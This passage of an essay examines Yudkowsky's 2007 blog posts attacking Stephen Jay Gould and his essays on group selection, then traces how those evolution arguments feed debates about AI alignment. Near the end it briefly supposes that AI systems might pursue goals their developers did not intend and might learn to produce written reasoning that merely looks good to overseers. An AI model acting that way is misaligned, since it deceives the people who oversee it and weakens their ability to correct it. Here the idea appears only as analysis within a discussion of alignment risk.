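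Coyne is perhaps the most useful source, because he appears on Tooby's list and later gave a fuller opinion. In 2015, on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he called Gould arrogant and unkind to students, and said he could think of very few concrete discoveries Gould had made. He also credited Gould with helping to make palaeobiology respectable again and with making the public aware of evolution. In *Bret Weinstein embarrasses himself again* (2024), on the same blog, he still rejected punctuated equilibrium as a likely explanation of gaps in the fossil record.

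Gagler reports that students in 2026 still learn about punctuated equilibrium and spandrels, and that teachers present Gould as relevant to current debates about progress and about how much of evolution is adaptive. Gagler thought it unfair to call Gould's reputation mud. Gagler is one student and can't speak for every department. Teachers also cover ideas they disagree with, but they don't usually spend class time on someone they regard as a fraud.

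All this suggests that Gould's reputation was divided. Many biologists who studied adaptation and behaviour thought poorly of his theories, and some thought poorly of him. Palaeontologists had more reason to be grateful to him. "Mud" describes the first group's opinion fairly well, but Yudkowsky attributed that opinion to evolutionary biologists in general.

### Rosser against Yudkowsky

Barkley Rosser, an economist who had written about evolutionary theory, defended Gould in the comments on the post. He said he had spoken with some of the most senior evolutionary theorists, who found Gould's celebrity and eccentricities amusing but didn't consider him worthless. He called Tooby's letter half a whine, and challenged anyone to name a new idea in evolutionary theory from the past 50 years that was more important than punctuated equilibrium.

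Yudkowsky offered ten, including reciprocal altruism and the gene's-eye view, and asked what punctuated equilibrium implied for anyone but palaeontologists. Rosser never gave a very good answer to that. He also admitted that he had not read *Full House*, and much of what he wrote about selection at several levels had no bearing on whether Gould had misreported his colleagues. Another commenter also objected that this material was irrelevant, and said the same of Gould's importance as a theorist.

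Rosser referred Yudkowsky to a relevant source, Gould's 2002 book *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory*, which is more than 1,400 pages long. Rosser said that the book discussed Williams at length and with respect, and that Gould admitted some of his misstatements in the ninth chapter. Yudkowsky borrowed a copy and flipped through that chapter's nearly 300 pages in one evening, because the book was due back the next day. He found nothing that excused Gould. Williams was not in the table of contents, and a chapter on mid-century theory listed books only up to 1963.

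Yudkowsky was open about how little he had read, but what he found counts partly against him. The index had several entries for Williams, and he turned to a discussion of group selection in which Gould accused Williams of reductionism. So by 2002, at least, Gould was arguing with Williams in print rather than writing as if Williams had never existed.

### What would show fraud?

The post gives no evidence that Gould knew his colleagues had abandoned the idea of progress and wrote the opposite, which is what it would take to show that he lied about it. Such evidence might be a private letter, or a quotation he had altered to make a colleague sound like a believer.

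Yudkowsky's looser standard requires only that Gould persisted in self-serving errors and kept the corrections from his readers. There is some evidence that he did, though on other subjects. Dennett says he sent Gould the chapters criticizing him more than a year before the book went to the publisher, spent several hours with him going over objections, and revised the draft wherever Gould persuaded him. Dennett then sent Gould passages that seemed to show Gould changing his story about punctuated equilibrium, and got no answer. Gould says he supplied every paper Dennett asked for and gave up because Dennett's mind was made up.

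Dennett also pointed out what looks like a misreading. Gould quoted him as saying that adaptation "plays a crucial role in the analysis of every biological event". Dennett replied that he had been writing about adaptationist thinking, a method of analysis, and that he had repeatedly allowed for other causes such as comets. Gould's published answer dismissed the letter as having no content and did not address this point.

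In the same article, Gould quoted Maynard Smith's insult but stopped just before the sentence accusing him of giving non-biologists "a largely false picture of the state of evolutionary theory". He then called the attack "empty of content", though he had left out its most serious part. Readers could have seen the original in the same magazine 18 months earlier, but the omission was still not a candid way to answer a critic.

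Gould need not have lied to do any of this. He thought the gene-centred view was a "logically flawed and basically foolish caricature" of Darwin, and someone who believes that will tend to sincerely describe the debate as still open, or as won by his own side. This explanation also fits his record better than Vassar's suggestion that he never grasped what Williams's followers were saying, since he spent years arguing with them.

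### Morton's skulls

A separate dispute is a test of how Gould handled data. Samuel George Morton, a physician in nineteenth-century Philadelphia, measured the capacity of hundreds of skulls and ranked human races by their average capacity. He first filled the skulls with seed and later switched to lead shot, which packs more consistently. Gould reanalysed the published figures in 1978, and again in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He noticed that the switch to shot had raised the average for African skulls more than the average for white ones, and suspected that Morton had unconsciously packed the seed more loosely in skulls he expected to be small.

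Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured about half of the collection and reported in *The Mismeasure of Science* (2011) that Morton's errors were few and didn't favour his racial views. They concluded that the bias was in Gould's analysis. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post took this to mean that Gould had "made it up".

The philosopher Michael Weisberg objected in *Remeasuring Man* (2014) that new measurements could only check the figures from lead shot, which Gould had accepted, while Gould's suspicion was about the figures from seed. Weisberg agreed that Gould had made mistakes but thought his main argument survived. Jonathan Kaplan and colleagues, in *Gould on Morton, Redux* (2015), blamed both sides. They agreed with Gould that Morton's averages were misleading, but argued that he was wrong to think such a haphazard collection could yield better ones.

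Then Paul Mitchell found Morton's own records of the seed measurements for individual skulls. In *The Fault in His Seeds* (2018), he reported that they don't support Gould's suspicion. Mitchell argued that Morton's bias was instead in how he interpreted the data, noting that the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had collected similar data and used it to argue for racial equality.

So Gould was wrong about the seed, and probably too ready to believe the worst of Morton. But Gould worked from published tables that anyone could check, and he accused Morton of unconscious bias, not of cheating. The episode shows that Gould read the evidence in a careless and partisan way, but not that he invented data.

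### Verdict first, argument second

The post came up again in September 2023, when LessWrong users argued about whether a critic should address an author's claims before attacking the author. Yudkowsky had defended this as a rule of good conduct. Zack Davis disputed the rule in *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism*, which links to the Gould post, and a reply defended it four days later.

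The Gould post is an awkward precedent for Yudkowsky because he breaks the rule in its first paragraph. Before describing any argument from *Full House*, he tells readers that Gould's reputation is mud and accuses him of "deliberate misrepresentation of science". In the last paragraph, he says that Gould deceived the public "knowingly or unknowingly". Davis could fairly say that a critic who has already reached a verdict may as well state it at the start, but here the opening verdict is stronger than the one Yudkowsky was prepared to defend at the end. Someone who read only the opening would take away the less supported version.

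## What does the post do in Yudkowsky's argument about optimizers?

Yudkowsky wrote about evolution in November 2007 to prepare for an argument about AI. In *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, posted on 6 December, he explains that he kept meeting people who thought they had found one simple goal that would make a superintelligent machine safe. He wanted to show how badly people judge what a simple goal leads to, and the strongest real example he knew was a mistake some biologists made about animal populations before 1966. Explaining it required an introduction to evolution, which grew into several posts.

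In that account he names about thirty posts and explains how he came to write them. They don't include the attack on Gould or the failed 25-megabyte calculation that led to it.

### The posts around it

GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors LessWrong, dates two of the evolution posts to 2 November. In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky points out that foxes look designed to catch rabbits and rabbits look designed to escape foxes, which would be an odd thing for a single designer to want. He explains that a gene spreads only if its own effects lead to more copies of it. No "Evolution Fairy" looks over nature and picks out good ideas. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. A painless death would not change how many offspring they have, so selection does not favor it.

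Yudkowsky compares evolution to Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In a later summary, *Evolution As Alien God*, he explains that he does this because even people who know evolution has no mind tend to picture a helpful spirit that improves species.

The other post of 2 November, *The Wonder of Evolution*, warns against praising selection too highly, since the remarkable thing is that it works at all. The next day, in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky calculated how slow it is. A helpful mutation takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N individuals, where s is the advantage it gives. If its carriers have 3 per cent more children and the population is 100,000, it takes 768 generations. Most such mutations die out early, and the chance that one spreads is only about 2s, or 6 per cent in this case. In a population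 of a million, he reckons, the same mutation might turn up once in a hundred generations. It would then take about 1,700 generations, on average, for one to appear that goes on to spread.

Yudkowsky calls selection the first "optimization process", his term for anything that steers outcomes into a small and otherwise unlikely set. A human programmer is another and can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

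The failed calculation followed on 4 November and the attack on Gould on 6 November. The latter post advised readers to discard any beliefs they had taken from Gould, and one commenter asked whether criticizing one biologist was off-topic for a blog about bias. The advice also doesn't entirely suit the surrounding posts, because Gould had argued at book length in *Full House* that evolution isn't heading anywhere in particular. Someone who had just read that book would have had less to unlearn before *An Alien God* than most people.

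On the blog, the speed-limit calculation and the Gould post came right after *Evolutions Are Stupid*. The 2015 book of the Sequences, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, leaves out both posts at this point. In the online edition at Read the Sequences, *Evolutions Are Stupid* still ends with a promise of "more exciting mathematical bounds on evolution", but the next essay is about corporations and nanodevices. The essays on group selection are no weaker without the two posts.

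### Foxes that hold back

On 7 November, the day after the Gould post, Yudkowsky finally reached his example in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. Several biologists, including the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, had believed that predators limit their breeding so that they don't exhaust their prey. The idea is appealing, and a person designing a toy world of foxes and rabbits would probably include it.

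A gene for having fewer cubs can't become more common within a population, because foxes without the gene leave more offspring. Supporters of the idea therefore turned to group selection, the survival or reproduction of whole groups. If foxes live in mostly separate groups, the groups that breed freely will eat all their rabbits and starve, and foxes from the restrained groups can then move into the empty territory.

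Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible but thinks the conditions are very demanding. When some foxes hold back, their greedier neighbours eat the spare rabbits. Restraint spreads only if C/B < F<sub>ST</sub>, where C is what the restrained animal loses, B is what its neighbours gain, and F<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness between neighbours. Suppose a fox gives up one cub and the uneaten rabbits feed four more cubs nearby. Restraint would then spread only if the foxes that benefit were, on average, more closely related to it than half-siblings are.

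He also cites a simulation in which restraint lowers an animal's fitness by 3 per cent. All-altruist groups do twice as well as all-selfish ones. Altruists and selfish animals coexist when groups have 25 members and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. Selfish animals take over completely if groups have 50 members, or if restraint lowers fitness by 6 per cent. When the reduction is more than 10 per cent, restraint survives only in groups of about five.

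Yudkowsky says the matter was settled because real predators didn't restrain themselves and predator and prey populations crash all the time. He gives no reference for this and admits he has forgotten which species the dispute was about.

Commenters objected that many animals limit their breeding, noting that elephants have few young and that rabbits reabsorb their fetuses under stress. Yudkowsky answered that an animal may well leave more surviving offspring by laying four big eggs instead of eight small ones, and that this isn't a sacrifice for the sake of others. He added that Williams had examined the apparent cases of restraint and found that they closely matched what was best for the individual.

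Tooby (2023), in *On THE FALSE ALLURE OF GROUP SELECTION*, tells the same history and calls the rejection of such ideas the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin. His own field, evolutionary psychology, builds on that advance, so his claim deserves some skepticism. But even Barkley Rosser, who argued for selection at several levels, agreed that Williams was right about Wynne-Edwards.

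### Wade's beetles

Yudkowsky's most vivid evidence is a 1970s experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who recreated in the laboratory the extreme conditions that group selection seemed to need. Wade repeatedly bred flour beetles from the groups with the fewest adults. By Yudkowsky's account, the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" rather than restrain their breeding. He calls this result "massively obvious in retrospect".

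Wade also selected other groups for large numbers. After nine rounds, the groups selected for large numbers averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small numbers averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

The cannibalism is harder to confirm. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked up the paper Yudkowsky cites and reported in a footnote to *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024) that he couldn't find the result there. Adults from the low-number lines ate eggs and larvae at a lower rate than control beetles, and at about the same rate as adults from the high-number lines. He saw nothing specifically about female larvae. He allows that Yudkowsky may have had a different paper in mind.

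If Carlsmith read the chart correctly, adults eating eggs and larvae can't explain a ninefold difference in numbers, so something else must have kept the small groups small. It may have been lower fertility, which would be uncomfortably close to what the romantics had expected. Yudkowsky's remark about obviousness then looks unfortunate, because a grim result, like a pleasant one, can seem obvious just by fitting what the reader already thinks nature is like.

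The case against self-sacrificing foxes rests on the mathematics and on what predators do in the wild, so it doesn't depend on the beetle experiment. But Yudkowsky repeated the cannibalism story in two later essays as the experiment's actual outcome, and in both he used it to contrast what people expected with what selection produced.

### The return of group selection

A commenter on the essay, under the heading *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, argued that Wade's experiment proves group selection works. Wade had selected for low numbers of beetles and got them, the commenter said, and it doesn't matter how the beetles managed it. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky had never denied this and was criticizing the idea that selection would favour genes that harm the individual for the good of the group.

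The commenter was right about the laboratory experiments. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a supporter's account, describes a symposium where Wade's former student Charles Goodnight reviewed them and concluded that group selection had been effective in every one. Maynard Smith, a leading critic of group selection, also spoke at the symposium.

Outside the laboratory there is much less agreement. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, a study of Japanese quail, lists the conditions that favor group selection: small groups of close relatives, little migration between groups, and the complete extinction of failed groups. It reports that most biologists think these conditions are too rare for the classical theory to explain much cooperation, though the debate continues. Pinker (2012), in *THE FALSE ALLURE OF GROUP SELECTION*, complained that the new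 group selectionists write as if they had already won.

Supporters now usually speak of multilevel selection, which combines selection within groups and between groups. David Sloan Wilson (2017), in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, quotes the view that many biologists regard it as "ultimately equivalent" to kin selection, the theory that animals help relatives who carry the same genes. Either method, correctly applied, gives the same change in gene frequencies. If so, the revival of group selection doesn't make a gene for restraint any more likely to spread among Wynne-Edwards's foxes.

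It does complicate the example. Yudkowsky noted in the original essay that group selection had revived in a "drastically different form", and that evolved ways of punishing cheats "change the game entirely". So selection sometimes does produce cooperation that people would like, and a prediction isn't wrong merely because it is attractive. But the *Group selection* wiki entry on his own site, LessWrong, described the episode as a clear-cut case of the dangers of anthropomorphism. An editor, Phil Goetz, added a section with a contrary view, and another editor later removed it.

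### From foxes to AI

Yudkowsky drew the general lesson on 10 November in *Fake Optimization Criteria*. People can argue that almost any goal supports almost any action. An Inquisitor, for example, can argue that God's love requires burning heretics. Such arguments are hard to refute because human motives are mixed and nobody can work out exactly what a moral principle recommends. Natural selection is a simpler case because its criterion is known, its results can be observed, and it has no political or kind motives. Yudkowsky argues that if biologists could persuade themselves that this criterion would produce self-denying foxes, people will do worse with anything more complicated.

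*Anthropomorphic Optimism*, which Yudkowsky posted on 4 August 2008, explains how the mistake happens. A tribe short of food might agree that each couple should have only one child. It wouldn't occur to them to have as many children as possible and eat each other's daughters. A brain looks for solutions its owner will like and never generates most of the others, which saves a lot of time. But how a solution ranks depends on who or what is ranking it, and natural selection doesn't rank solutions by what the tribe would like.

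People rarely give up their conclusion when someone points this out. They look for a reason why selection's own criterion would favor the same outcome. Yudkowsky thinks group selection began as such a reason. He then remarks that there is "a fairly heavy subtext here about Unfriendly AI", meaning AI whose goals conflict with human welfare. Someone who imagines a machine instructed to end hunger will probably think of better farms, although a world without people would also have no hunger. If that person then argues that any intelligent machine would choose the farms, the argument has the same structure as the one about foxes.

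The commenter J Thomas objected that humans short of resources have chosen ugly solutions, enslaving their neighbours and preventing them from having children. He suggested that Yudkowsky had missed this because he was a good man, and so had "applied anthropomorphic optimism to human beings". Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed no human would think of such things, only that they hadn't occurred to the group selectionists, and that anthropomorphism is often "1st-World-o-morphism". This is a large concession, because if the blind spot comes partly from a comfortable upbringing, asking people with different histories should help more than it would if the limit were built into every human brain.

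Carlsmith raises a more serious difficulty. He accepts the rule that nobody should believe something because they want it to be true, but separates it from claims about how far parents, institutions or AI systems deserve trust. He argues that Yudkowsky mixes the two, and often accuses people of wishful thinking when they disagree with him about trust. Someone may expect an AI system to behave well because of tests and experience with similar systems. That person could be mistaken, but the fox story gives no reason to think so. The story can discredit an argument supported only by the appeal of its conclusion.

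None of this depends on Gould. Foxes would still breed freely even if he had described his colleagues fairly, and fraud on his part wouldn't be evidence about machines. Writers on AI still use the group-selection essay. For example, a LessWrong primer on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) linked to it in January 2026.

### Condoms and AI training

Arguments about AI now also use evolution to illustrate what an optimizer produces, rather than how people predict it. In "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers", posted on 11 November 2007, Yudkowsky argues that animals act on drives that helped their ancestors reproduce, without aiming at reproduction. In "Thou Art Godshatter", posted two days later, he points out that nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and that people feel no instinctive revulsion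 at condoms. Similarly, a taste for calories was useful when food was scarce, and people still have it although food is no longer scarce.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that selection favoured reproduction but produced creatures who want other things, so developers who train an AI to behave well may also get one with other goals.

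Unlike the warning about wishful thinking, this argument requires selection and AI training to be alike in the relevant way. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, denies that they are. He is responding to the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow its developers' control, much as human abilities grew suddenly once people had culture. The animals of one generation together go through billions of steps of learning, but what they learned is lost when they die, and the next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes. Culture let humans pass on what they had learned. In AI training, each step of learning already builds on the last in the same network, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar leap.

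A defender of the comparison can accept all this and still use the example of condoms. Pope's argument is about how fast abilities grow, and people's wants could differ from what selection favoured even if human abilities had grown at a steady pace.

Developers also have an advantage over natural selection when an AI writes out its reasoning, because they can reward or correct the steps as well as the result. An animal's experiences, by contrast, aren't written into its offspring's genes. The developers' advantage lasts only while AI systems reason in words people can read, and even then a system might learn to produce reasoning that merely looks good.

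A further objection comes from Yudkowsky's own early posts. In *Evolutions Are Stupid* he stressed that selection can't plan ahead, learn from a single test or change several parts at once, while human designers can do all three. The people who train AI systems can likewise notice a bad result and start again. The usual answer is that these people choose the data and the targets, but an automatic procedure makes billions of small adjustments, and nobody designed their combined effect on the system's motives. In that respect training is closer to selection than to ordinary programming. Evidence from human evolution can't settle how close it is, because that is a question about AI systems. Humans are one example of an optimizer producing minds with aims of their own, which shows that this can happen but not how often it would.
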